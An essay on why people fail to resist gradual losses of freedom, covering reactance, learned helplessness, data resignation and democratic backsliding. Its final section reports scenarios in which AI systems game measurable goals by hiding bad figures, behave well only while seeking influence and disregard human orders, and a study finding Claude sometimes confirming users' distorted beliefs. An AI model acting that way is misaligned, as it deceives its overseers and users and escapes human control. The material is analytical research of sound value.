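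Brehm used "freedom" narrowly, to mean acts and choices that a person believes she could make now or very soon. A patient who never thought she could read her doctor's notes has no reason to feel reactance when the clinic locks them away. Reactance can also make the lost option more attractive. In an early experiment by Brehm and colleagues, people rated a record as much more desirable if they learned that they couldn't have it as a gift and had to choose another.

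Reactance is stronger when the freedom matters more to the person, when the threat is greater and when the threat affects a wider range of behaviour. *Analysis and Psychoeducational Implications of the Behavior Factor During the COVID-19 Emergency* also describes boomerang effects, in which people do more of what a rule forbids or of something similar, such as smoking more after a ban on drugs.

How much a freedom matters to people depends partly on whether they want to use it. *Reactance revisited* reports a survey of 1,394 Americans in which vaccine mandates provoked more reactance in people who hadn't planned to get vaccinated, while vaccine shortages provoked more in people who had. A government or company that removed freedoms one at a time could therefore expect little resistance if it started with those that few people use.

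Early experiments inferred reactance from its effects, such as the higher rating of the record. In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen described it as a combination of anger and negative thoughts, both of which people can report. *Salzburger State Reactance Scale (SSR Scale)* (Sittenthaler, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues, 2015) presents a questionnaire that separately measures the experience of reactance, aggressive intentions and negative attitudes. Separate scores are useful for studying decline, because a person can be angry about a loss without intending to act on it.

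A good justification for a restriction doesn't necessarily prevent anger. In *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, a study of 57 people, felt reactance averaged 3.84 after an illegitimate restriction, 3.78 after a legitimate one and 2.19 in the control group.

### When people give up

In 1967 Martin Seligman, Steven Maier and Bruce Overmier reported that dogs that had received inescapable electric shocks often failed to escape later shocks, even though they only had to jump over a low barrier. The researchers called this learned helplessness. According to *From helplessness to controllability*, Maier and Seligman argued that the animals had learned that nothing they did affected the shocks. Their definition of control compares two probabilities:

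control = *P*(outcome | act) − *P*(outcome | no act)

If a landlord repairs mould in 5% of months whether or not the tenant writes to him, the tenant has no control over repairs. If writing raises the rate to 30%, the tenant's control is 0.25, the difference between the two rates. But the tenant's behaviour depends on how much control he thinks he has. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* points out that someone who has repeatedly failed may go on believing that effort is useless after it has become worthwhile.

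Camille Wortman and Brehm combined the theories of helplessness and reactance in 1975. In their model, people who expect to control an important outcome resist at first. If their efforts keep failing, they learn that they have no control and become passive. *Targets’ Coping Responses to Workplace Bullying* applies this model to university staff.

Some invented numbers show why earlier success could prolong resistance. Suppose a tenant estimates the chance that his next letter will work as

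(letters that worked + 1) / (letters sent + 2)

and stops writing when this falls to 20%. If he has never written before, he starts at 50% and stops after three failures. A tenant whose landlord had acted on nine of his ten previous letters would stop only after 38 failures in a row. Once either of them stops, he gets no new evidence, so he won't find out if the landlord becomes more responsive.

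On these assumptions, tenants could keep writing for years to a landlord who gradually became less responsive, because an occasional repair would keep their estimates above 20%. People would then keep resisting for longer during a slow decline than if the landlord suddenly stopped answering.

Experiments on Wortman and Brehm's model have produced mixed results. In *Reactance and helplessness following exposure to unsolvable problems*, students attempted zero, one or four unsolvable problems before doing another task. After one unsolvable problem, students who tended to blame themselves for bad events were more frustrated and hostile than those who tended to blame outside causes, and they did better on the next task. After four, they felt less competent and performed worse than the other group. This fits the predicted shift from resistance to passivity, but the evidence for it is only a difference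 between the two groups. The sociologist Peggy Thoits described the experimental evidence on whether people give up or try harder as inconsistent.

Maier and Seligman reversed part of their theory in 2016. They had assumed that animals start out expecting some control and learn to be helpless. According to *Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing*, the newer view is that animals and people expect no control by default, and passivity is the normal response. If they discover they have control, brain circuits suppress the passivity and they start trying to act.

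If this is right, people can be passive without ever having tried and failed. Suppose a company used to let its staff set their own rotas and has slowly taken that power away. Employees who remember setting their rotas have learned that they can influence them, and they may resist. New recruits have never learned this, so they may accept the manager's rota from their first day. Resistance could therefore disappear through staff turnover, without anybody changing their mind. However, the theory is based on animals and short-lived shocks, so applying it to gradual change in a workplace is a big extrapolation.

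### When people come round to a restriction

People can also stop objecting to a restriction because they change their view of it, which psychologists call rationalisation. A person who rationalises a ban finds more to like about it, or decides that she didn't care much about what it forbids.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalise restrictions that are certain and resist those that might still fail. In their study, 76 students read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read instead that officials still had to vote on the law and would probably pass it.

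Compared with students who had not read about a law, those who thought one was certain viewed lower limits more favourably (*p* = 0.04), and those who thought it depended on a vote viewed them less favourably (*p* = 0.06). Both effects came from students who often drove in the city, as one would expect if people resist or rationalise a restriction only when it affects them.

To test whether the students had inferred that a law facing no opposition must be a good one, the researchers gave 258 Americans similar information about a ban on using a phone while driving, set in either the United States or India. The ban was described as certain, very likely or somewhat likely, and a control group read only about the dangers. When the ban was certain, people who read about it in the United States said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them than did people who read about it in India.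 When the ban was uncertain, the United States group said it mattered more.

The published *p*-values for this experiment are too small. A comparison of two groups has one degree of freedom in the numerator, but the paper gives three, the number for a comparison of four groups. The last column of the table shows *p*-values recalculated from the published *F* values.

| Comparison | *F* | Published *p* | Recalculated *p* |
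|---|---|---|---|
| Certain ban, United States or India | 10.92 | < 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Very likely ban, United States or India | 4.45 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Somewhat likely ban, United States or India | 4.62 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Certain American ban or no ban | 3.55 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Very likely American ban or no ban | 2.77 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Somewhat likely American ban or no ban | 5.46 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

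The main result still holds, because the test of whether the difference between countries depended on certainty did compare four conditions (*p* < 0.001). There is less evidence that phone use mattered less to people told a ban was certain than to people told of no ban, which is the comparison that best represents rationalisation.

No direct replication of either experiment seems to exist. The nearest test, in *Turning Restriction Into Change*, compared a voluntary environmental initiative with two mandatory versions. Neither mandatory version provoked significantly more reactance than the voluntary one, but the study had about 110 participants and could have missed a moderate effect.

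### Before and after a rule takes effect

Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, found further evidence by questioning people in the days before and after an expected change. San Franciscans rationalised a ban on plastic water bottles more once it had taken effect, and people in Ontario did the same with a smoking ban. For the third study, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 621 Americans about Donald Trump in December, in mid-January and in the three days after his first inauguration. Nearly twice as many became more positive about him as became more negative. The shift appeared even among people who said they had learned nothing new and disapproved of how he had handled the inauguration.

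Experience of a policy's benefits is unlikely to explain the effect, because a few days give people little time to see them. The size of the effect probably varies by issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while attitudes shifted less after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage.

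Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, examined the same pattern on a larger scale. They used surveys of 49,674 people and six preregistered experiments with 4,629 participants. The surveys covered workplace smoking bans in Europe, American seatbelt laws and Dutch speed limits. In the experiments, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025), half the participants considered a measure that was about to begin, while the others imagined it had already been in force for a year. Reactance was lower towards rules already in force.

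Granulo and colleagues argue that people first focus on what they will lose from a change, and later pay more attention to its benefits for society. Telling people about the benefits beforehand reduced their initial reactance. Uncertainty could also explain part of the difference, since people can still hope to stop a planned law. Smoking bans and speed limits protect the public, but a person who loses some freedom only so that a company can make more money has fewer benefits to focus on.

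Munz, Greenberg and Morwitz (2025), in *Bounded Rationalization*, argue that people rationalise an outcome once they accept it as settled, whether or not they chose it. They can accept it without liking it. In one of the paper's seven experiments, participants imagined that their employer had booked them a hotel, and then gave less weight to its drawbacks than they had two weeks earlier. However, the process has to seem fair. In an experiment that Costa describes in *When Acceptance Kicks In, We Start Liking What We Get*, participants who were told they could choose a free gift, but then weren't allowed to, did not rationalise the gift they received.

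Earlier theories held that people adjust their attitudes to fit their actions only if they chose those actions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports a large test of one classic version of this idea. Participants' attitudes changed whether or not they had acted freely. This result undermines the older theory but is compatible with Munz and colleagues' claim that choice isn't necessary.

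### Restrictions that arrive in small steps

These experiments compared restrictions that were certain with ones that were not, or planned rules with existing ones. None compared a gradual restriction with a sudden one, so any conclusion about small steps is an inference.

People may resist a loss of freedom less when it comes in small steps, partly because small steps attract less attention. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people responded favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. People who could focus on the restriction resisted it. In their 2012 paper, Laurin and colleagues concede that some changes may be too sudden or abhorrent to rationalise even when they are certain, such as a government announcing that it will arrange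 all marriages. People might rationalise such a change if it came in stages.

For example, an employee is allowed to work from home five days a week, but her company takes away one day each year and announces each cut as final. The first cut removes 20% of her remaining days at home, and later cuts remove 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%. If her reactance depends on the share of her remaining freedom that a cut removes, she will object more each year. A sudden ban would remove all five days while she still had the strongest reason to fight. But if she rationalises each cut, by the fourth year she may have decided that working from home wasn't that useful, so losing half of her remaining days may bother her less than it otherwise would.

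Her reaction also depends on whether she expects another cut. She may rationalise the loss of days that are already gone, but Laurin and colleagues' results suggest that people resist when a loss is only possible, as it is for the days she still has. Brehm also thought that a threat to one freedom could imply threats to others. If she realises that the company is removing one day a year, the second cut should provoke her more than the same cut would on its own. Small steps therefore reduce resistance most reliably when people don't recognise them as a series.

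### Why people hand over personal data

Many people say they care about privacy but give companies personal data in return for small discounts. Marketers often describe this as a trade-off. In their view, people value the discount or the service more than the information, so their behaviour shows what they really want.

Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015), in *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, proposed that most of these people are resigned instead. They defined resignation as believing that an undesirable outcome is inevitable and feeling powerless to stop it. In their representative survey of about 1,500 Americans, more than half did not want to lose control of their information but believed they already had.

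In the same survey, more than 90% disagreed that a discount is a fair exchange for companies collecting information about them without their knowledge, and 55% were uncomfortable with companies using data on their shopping or browsing to improve products (Fortune, 2015). The first group may have objected mainly to the secrecy, so the 55% figure is better evidence of how people felt about collection itself. A large minority apparently didn't mind.

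The fact that many people hold both beliefs doesn't show that one explains the other. If 80% of people want control over their data and 70% think they have lost it, 56% will hold both beliefs even if the two are unrelated. The survey shows that many people dislike the loss and regard it as complete, but not that this is why they accept discounts.

Suppose a shop offers a customer $2 off in exchange for her purchase history. She thinks that if she refuses, the shop still has a 95% chance of getting the history from someone else. If keeping it private is worth $20 to her, refusing gains her only 5% of that, or $1, so she takes the discount. She would take it even if her privacy were worth $39. The marketers' conclusion that she values her privacy at less than $2 would follow only if refusing were certain to keep the history private.

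The calculation could also explain a surprising result. Turow and colleagues found that people who knew more about how marketers use personal data were more likely to accept discounts when the offer was realistic. A less informed customer might think that refusing gives her a 50% chance of keeping her history private. Refusing would then be worth $10 to her, so she would turn down the $2. Penn Today's *Penn Study* emphasises that ignorance of digital commerce can't explain why people hand over their data. But the result doesn't rule out the trade-off view, since people who understand data collection might have concluded that it does them little harm.

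Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, developed the idea into a theory. They define digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control what digital organisations know about them but feel unable to. They call it a rational response to surveillance and argue that ordinary corporate practices encourage it. For example, a company might offer privacy settings but spread them over so many pages that customers give up. The claim that resignation is rational is more secure than the claim that companies encourage it. Resignation is sensible if refusing makes little difference, but the theory alone can't show how far companies cause the feeling, because they might benefit from it without producing it.

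Respondents also answered the survey only once, in 2015, so it can't show how many Americans are resigned in 2026, or whether those who were resigned in 2015 had once resisted, as Wortman and Brehm's model would predict. Some may never have felt in control of their data.

### Noticing and minding without acting

Research on certainty suggests that people rationalise a loss they regard as inevitable. Yet more than half of the Americans in Turow and colleagues' survey believed that they had already lost control of their data and still didn't want this. They may never have accepted how it happened. Munz and colleagues found that people don't rationalise an outcome when the process seems unfair, and nearly everyone in the survey objected to companies collecting data without their knowledge. Many other respondents may have rationalised the loss, but the survey would have counted them as not resigned.

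Resignation and rationalisation are failures at different stages. A customer who rationalises has noticed the loss but no longer thinks it is bad. A resigned customer notices the loss and thinks it is bad, and in many cases it still troubles her, but she doesn't act. The survey is better evidence of her judgment than of her feelings, because someone can want control back without often being upset about having lost it. She may also know that companies hold a lot of her data but not notice when they start to collect more.

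Both kinds of customer take the discount, but they should behave differently if a new law lets them give it up and be certain that nobody will collect their purchase history.

| Why she accepted the discount | Does she know about the collection? | Does she object to it? | When refusing becomes effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hasn't noticed the collection | No | Not until someone tells her | Keeps the discount |
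| She values the discount more | Yes | Perhaps a little | Keeps the discount |
| She has rationalised the loss | Yes | No longer | Keeps the discount, at least at first |
| She is resigned | Yes | Yes | Gives up the discount |

Many refusals soon after such a law took effect would be strong evidence of resignation. Few refusals would be harder to interpret, because people who have given up may not believe the law works. Seeing other customers refuse successfully might persuade them that refusing now makes a difference.

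## Whether citizens notice gradual democratic backsliding

Voters can remove a government, but elected leaders in Turkey, Hungary and elsewhere have weakened courts and the press and then won further elections. A common explanation, similar to the boiling frog story, is that each step was small and legal, so voters didn't see where the steps were leading.

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo argues that coups and open election-day fraud have become rarer since the Cold War, while executive aggrandizement has become more common. In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader removes checks on his own power one at a time, through votes, referendums or decrees. One of her examples is Turkey, where Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government passed more than 500 laws in its first two years. In 2004 it changed the penal code to let prosecutors charge journalists for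 discussing controversial subjects. A 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 a new law gave the justice minister more control over judges, and more than 3,000 of them lost their posts within six months.

Bermeo gives several reasons why such changes meet little resistance, only the first of which is about whether citizens notice them. Rules about electoral commissions or voter registration can seem too obscure to protest about. When judges and journalists object, governments can dismiss them as special interests. No single event prompts everyone to protest at once, and many voters support the leader anyway.

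Abels, Huttunen and colleagues (2024), in *Dodging the autocratic bullet*, compare the defenders of democracy to frogs in slowly heating water. They borrow a model of industrial accidents in which several layers of protection each absorb small faults, so there is no visible warning until the last layer fails. In a democracy, the layers are institutions such as courts and parliaments, along with unwritten rules of conduct. This is a plausible reason for people to underestimate a danger, but the historical evidence for it is weak. Abels and colleagues' clearest illustration is the unexpected collapse of Chilean democracy, which ended in the military coup of 1973, but people may have noticed the events before the coup and still failed to predict it.

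### Mild steps first or severe steps first

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models citizens who are uncertain about what their government intends. The government passes a reform that could later allow it to violate the rule of law, and citizens decide whether to replace the government. Even citizens who firmly oppose authoritarian rule may keep the government in office, and so allow backsliding. A survey experiment in Poland supported the model's predictions.

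Mild steps conceal a president's intent because many honest presidents would take them too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a citizen thinks there is a 20% chance that her new president wants to rule without limits. A president of that kind would certainly pass a particular court reform, but so would half of all honest presidents. After the reform, the probability that he is dangerous rises only to 33%. If he instead abolished the election commission, which a dangerous president would certainly do but only 5% of honest presidents would, it would rise to 83%.

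Four mild reforms of this kind would raise the probability to 80%, almost as high as the blatant act would, if the citizen adds them up. If she starts again from 20% each time, she never gets past 33%. Even if she adds them up, the president may control the courts by the time she is sure.

*Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo and Prato, 2021) gives a reason why a leader might start with a severe step. It assumes that citizens judge a leader against their expectations, and that an early attack on democratic norms lowers those expectations. Suppose the courts score 100 for independence. The president announces that he will abolish the constitutional court, and citizens now expect the score to fall to 60. He then settles for replacing some of its judges, which leaves the score at 80. Citizens are relieved because they expected 60. If he had replaced the judges without first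 threatening the court, they would have compared 80 with 100 and seen a loss.

Grillo and Prato conclude that gradual backsliding can make a leader more popular precisely because citizens dislike backsliding. In both theories, citizens know about every step, and the leader benefits from their uncertainty or from their lowered expectations.

### Six violations by a governor

Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, tested the effect of the order of violations in January 2024 with 4,234 American adults. Each imagined a state governor who belonged to their own party and shared their views on education funding, taxes, immigration and marijuana. Independents read about a governor from a randomly chosen party. The governor took six actions, three months apart in the story. After each one, people said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election.

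Three groups saw the same six violations in different orders. Yeung based the ranking on ratings from 1,568 other Americans.

| Violation, from most to least severe | Place in rising order | Place in falling order | Place in mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes to abolish the bipartisan election commission | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Signs a district map that gives the governor's party extra seats | 5 | 2 | 3 |
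| Rules by executive order when opponents don't pass favoured laws | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Bans rallies by the other party's extremists in the state capital | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Supervises police investigations of politicians | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Bars election officials from taking money from neutral non-profits | 1 | 6 | 6 |

A fourth group read about a governor whose actions were controversial but didn't violate democratic principles, such as vetoing a bill or delaying the budget. This makes the comparison stricter than one with a popular governor.

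| Order of violations | People | Increase in the likelihood of recall in any period, compared with no violations (95% interval) | Never voted for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising severity | 1,061 | 37% (24 to 52%) | 18 to 19% |
| Falling severity | 1,046 | 81% (63 to 101%) | 18 to 19% |
| Mixed | 1,067 | 43% (29 to 59%) | 18 to 19% |
| No violations | 1,060 | | 40% |

The increases are for people who had not yet voted for recall. They are rough averages, because the differences between the groups changed from one period to the next. The governor did worst when the acts became less severe over time. Yeung had predicted that the governor would do best when they became more severe, but the results for that order did not differ significantly from those for the mixed order (*p* = 0.36). One reason may be that the most severe act came late in both.

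After the first act, 52% of people in the falling group had voted for recall, compared with 30% in the rising group. After the second, the figures were 68% and 46%. By the sixth, they were almost equal. The order affected how soon people turned against the governor but had little effect on how many eventually did. Outside an experiment, even a delay could matter, because a leader might use it to make the next election unfair.

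Rising severity could have delayed opposition by concealing the governor's intentions, or simply because the total harm grew more slowly at first. Pretest ratings of harm ranged from 50 for the mildest act to 68 for the worst, on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a voter wants the governor out once the total harm passes 60. The worst act would exceed that limit immediately if it came first, while the mildest would not, even if she understood the governor's intentions equally well in both cases.

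The results fit less well with the idea that a severe first act lowers expectations. Of the 497 people who kept the governor after the worst act, 164 voted for recall after the next one, although it was milder. Those 164 seem to have been adding up the violations or to have disagreed with the average ranking of severity. But this was not a direct test of Grillo and Prato's theory, because their leader partly backs down after the first challenge, while Yeung's governor committed a new violation every time.

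The experiment's main limitation as a test of the boiling frog story is that it told participants about every act in plain words, with no other news around it. It shows how people respond to violations they know about, but can't show whether they would have noticed them. No group saw all six violations at once, so the experiment compared one gradual sequence with another, not gradual change with sudden change.

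People may also vote for recall more readily in a survey than in real life, where American voters have recalled only two governors. About 60% of respondents whose governor had committed no violations still voted at some point to remove that governor, who belonged to their own party. Violations raised that share by 21 percentage points.

### Recognising an undemocratic act

To test whether people notice backsliding, researchers have to describe a change without telling them that it is undemocratic. The conference abstract *How Ordinary Citizens Detect and Evaluate Democratic Regression* describes such an experiment, with samples of 1,000 people in Britain, the United States, Germany, Denmark and Spain. Participants read invented newspaper articles about small changes to elections, civil liberties or the courts in their own country. They could recognise backsliding, but mostly when it affected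 elections. They were less likely to recognise it when a leader justified the change in terms that matched their own politics. The abstract calls these results "very preliminary", and the main analysis had not yet taken place.

Voters in Africa seem to respond to open abuses and not to subtle ones. In *Visibility of autocratization and election outcomes*, Hern (2025) examined 98 competitive elections in 25 countries between 1991 and 2023 and found that voters removed leaders who attacked democracy, but only when the attacks were visible. Hern counted attacks as visible if they were public and hard to defend as democratic, and some were also physically violent. Arresting an opposition candidate on dubious grounds would count, but an obscure change to legislative voting rules would not.

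This is the best evidence that subtlety protects leaders, because it comes from real elections, but it has two weaknesses. Leaders may turn to open repression when they already expect to lose, a possibility that Hern examined in nine recent elections. Visible acts also tend to be more harmful, so voters may have been punishing the harm. Subtlety is different from slowness, since a technical change to the electoral rules could escape notice even if it took effect overnight, while an arrest can attract attention even as the tenth step in a series.

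People can also know what a leader did and disagree that it was undemocratic. Hern describes a 2022 study in which Guy Grossman and colleagues found that some Americans regard whatever an elected leader does as democratic by definition. In 2023 Suthan Krishnarajan argued that voters convince themselves that their own side's violations are democratic. The blue-dot experiments suggest that people may also stop counting minor acts as violations once violations become common.

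### Telling Hungarians about gradual erosion

If people miss backsliding because they see only separate events, showing them the pattern should help them notice it. In *Cracks in the System*, Orosz, Salamon and colleagues tested this with 1,175 adults in Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's government had been weakening democratic institutions for more than a decade. One group read personal accounts and expert comments about how authoritarian rule builds up through small legal changes. Another read about signs that an authoritarian government is weakening, such as officials defecting and the public mocking its propaganda. A control group read about healthy competition. Everyone then explained the main idea of what they had read as if to a younger person.

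Next, they rated five statements by a political leader, including one that independent courts must not stand in the way of the nation's interests. They also read about a real bill to restrict foreign-funded organisations and independent media. The scales run from 1 to 6, except in the last row, which runs from 1 to 7. Asterisks mark reliable differences from the control group.

| Average rating | Control | Gradual build-up | Signs of weakness |
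|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the statements | 2.82 | 2.72 | 2.53* |
| How authoritarian they sounded | 3.89 | 4.03 | 4.21* |
| Concern about authoritarianism | 4.08 | 4.19 | 4.42* |
| Moral outrage | 3.36 | 3.56* | 3.75* |
| Threat to democracy | 3.97 | 4.12 | 4.32* |
| Negative feelings about the government behind the bill | 3.80 | 4.17* | 4.35* |

The story of gradual erosion reliably changed only people's feelings, and the result for outrage was borderline (*p* = 0.0497). Its other effects were in the expected direction but too small to rule out chance. Orosz and colleagues had predicted that the erosion story would help people recognise authoritarian statements more than the story about weakness would. Neither story changed how many people supported the bill.

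The researchers suggest that Hungarians had already heard a great deal about democratic erosion, so another account of it told them little. If so, failure to notice was not the main problem. Consistent with this, even the control group rated the statements above the middle of the scale for both authoritarian tone and threat. Alternatively, they suggest that people who learn how authoritarian rule develops but see no way to end it may become resigned. However, the participants judged a handful of blunt statements a few minutes after reading, so the experiment didn't test whether the story would help them spot the next small legal change.

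### Public and expert ratings of American democracy

Repeated surveys can show whether the public's view of democracy changes when specialists' views do. Bright Line Watch, a group of academics who monitor American democracy, has asked political scientists since 2017 and the public since 2018 to rate it on a scale from 0 to 100. *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025) reports the group's survey ratings.

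Between 2017 and 2024, the experts' average rating of democracy stayed between 61 and 70. It was lowest in October 2020 and was back at 69 in October 2024. The public's average was lower throughout but fairly stable, because when supporters of one party became more positive, supporters of the other usually became more negative. Judging by the experts' ratings, there was no steady decline in those years that the public could have failed to notice.

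Between November 2024 and February 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office and issued many executive orders, the experts' average rating fell suddenly from 67 to 55. Democrats' ratings fell almost as much, from 60 to 49. Republicans' ratings rose slightly, to 59, and the public as a whole gave 53, its lowest rating so far. These figures suggest that many ordinary people notice a rapid change, or at least hear about it, but they provide little evidence about whether people notice a slow one.

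Republicans' answers also show that people can report specific losses without lowering their overall rating. The share who thought that investigations of public officials were free from political influence fell by 12 percentage points in those three months, though Bright Line Watch cautions that some respondents may have been thinking of the Biden administration. At least 70% of Republicans approved of each Trump action in the survey, including the pardons for people charged over the attack on the Capitol. Among the experts, 95% called those pardons a threat to democracy. The survey question described the actions, so ignorance of them can't explain the approval.

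Experts are also an imperfect benchmark. In the same survey, the median expert put the chance that Trump would invoke the Insurrection Act before 2026 at 51%, while forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus put it at 20%. Bright Line Watch had previously found that its experts overestimate the probability of events that would harm democracy.

Andrew Little and Anne Meng argue that objective measures show less backsliding around the world than widespread alarm suggests. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, calls this an important point and notes that recent leaders have not entrenched themselves more effectively than past leaders did. The public may sometimes be right when it sees less decline than experts do. But objective measures such as election defeats could miss the subtle changes that Bermeo describes.

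### Other reasons to keep an undemocratic leader

Party loyalty can protect a leader even when critics have pointed out the danger. Bor and Mazepus (2026), in *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, showed 3,008 Americans a realistic news article about a state law that let an official order new elections if there was evidence of wrongdoing. The article quoted an opponent of the law and an independent organisation, which warned that it would allow the governor to take control of election results. Even so, people tolerated the law more when their own party had passed it. A second experiment, with 2,000 people in Poland, found the same partisan bias in responses to a plan to capture the media.

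Bor and Mazepus also varied whether the party defended its plan as the will of the majority or as protection against the other party. In the United States this made little difference, and many people couldn't remember the justification. In Poland, where the experiment made people pay attention to the justification, it slightly increased support among the party's own voters. Leaders may therefore gain less from democratic language than the preliminary five-country results suggest.

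Some voters knowingly accept a loss of democracy in return for something else. In 2020 Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik reported that only a small fraction of Americans put democratic principles first when choosing between candidates. The governor in Yeung's study faced no opponent, so people could vote for recall without helping the other party, which may be why so many did. Jacob's *Citizens as a democratic safeguard?* similarly distinguishes disapproving of a politician's actions from withdrawing support at the next election.

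Fear of the other party is another motive. Braley and colleagues report in *The Subversion Dilemma* that, among 1,973 Americans with a party preference, those who most feared that their opponents would subvert democracy were the most willing to subvert it themselves. In two experiments with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, reducing these fears, which were often exaggerated, made people more committed to democratic norms.

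Loyalty, trade-offs, fear and a majoritarian idea of democracy may explain much of the support for undemocratic leaders, but not why eroding democracy gradually should work better than seizing power suddenly. Uncertainty about a leader's intentions could explain that, because a sudden seizure of power would make those intentions clear.

Slowness can also make it harder for people to act together. A coup gives everyone who objects the same day to protest, but a series of small laws doesn't, so a citizen who thinks the tenth law has gone too far can't tell whether others agree. Haggard and Kaufman (2021) studied sixteen countries in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* and concluded that gradual abuses of power divide and disorient oppositions. Somer and McCoy (2026) write in *Alarm or Caution?* that even committed defenders of democracy often disagree about how urgent the danger is and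 how to respond. So a country could fail to resist a slow decline even if most of its citizens noticed it.

Such a failure need not be permanent. Polish voters re-elected President Andrzej Duda in 2020, after his allies in the Law and Justice party had spent years weakening the courts. In 2023 they voted the party out of government on a record turnout.

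## Losing autonomy to AI systems

Polish voters could still remove their government, but some AI researchers worry about a gradual loss of control that no election would reverse. In their scenarios, companies, governments and individuals hand more and more decisions to AI systems until people can no longer regain control.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described one such scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. For example, police can count reported crimes more easily than prevented ones. Machine learning makes organisations much better at reaching measurable goals, because a system can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever improves the figures. Christiano suggests that the police eventually improve their figures by suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security. At first people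 spot such problems and fix them, but later the systems become too complex for anyone to fix without relying on other systems that also pursue measurable goals.

Christiano's scenario could end abruptly. Some AI systems might seek influence for themselves and behave well only while that is useful to them. One day a general might issue an order and find that automated forces ignore it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI system sought power and AI never improved suddenly. In their view, economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because businesses and governments need their labour. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Governments funded by oil need their citizens less and tend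 to be less responsive to them. If AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, other governments might come to resemble those funded by oil. In the milder version of this scenario, people grow richer but lose influence. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford necessities.

### What people would have to miss

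Kulveit and colleagues cite a related "boiling frog scenario" by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which small AI risks accumulate until some event triggers a collapse. However, much of the argument that humans could gradually lose control to AI doesn't depend on anyone failing to notice the loss.

| Why people might lose control | Who argues this | Must people miss something? |
|---|---|---|
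| Companies and states that keep humans in charge fall behind those that don't | Both | No |
| Companies use profits from AI to influence governments and public opinion | Kulveit and colleagues | No |
| Automated police and armies make protest ineffective | Kulveit and colleagues | No |
| Rising prosperity hides the loss of influence | Both | Yes |
| AI systems improve the figures people rely on without improving what the figures are meant to measure | Christiano | Yes |
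| Nobody has seen an economy that doesn't need human workers, so people overlook how much that need protects them | Kulveit and colleagues | Yes |

Suppose two rival companies each value their position at 10 while both keep human managers. If only one hands its decisions to AI systems, its position is worth 12 and its rival's is worth 6. If both do, each position is worth 8. These invented figures include whatever the owners lose by giving up control. Each company does better by handing over its decisions, whatever the other does, so both end up with 8 instead of 10. They understand this outcome in advance, so more information would not help them, though an enforceable agreement between them would. The result is the same whether the handover takes a week or twenty years.

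Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", but their argument is mainly about coordination. Governments might try to protect workers, while companies that profit from replacing workers use their growing wealth to change government policy. Christiano likewise expects some countries to slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. He added in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that people who had delegated most work to more powerful systems would have nothing to go back to, and that the systems could stop them from trying.

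Where Christiano does rely on people failing to notice, they fail for a different reason than the subjects of the psychological experiments. A citizen with a perfect memory and a fixed standard would still think crime was falling if the police hid it. She needs honest figures, and a reminder of how things used to be would not help.

Both arguments also depend on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which examines the mechanisms behind Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit and colleagues' scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption of such accounts. If AI stopped improving before it could outperform managers, companies would face less competitive pressure to replace them.

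### Evidence from conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain worked at Anthropic, so they were studying their employer's product. The other two researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had already co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argued that AI could disempower people.

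This definition of disempowerment concerns a person's situation rather than her abilities. She is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. Losing a skill doesn't count in itself. A sailor who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where he wants.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The model Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

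| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's belief in a plot against him | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | A user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
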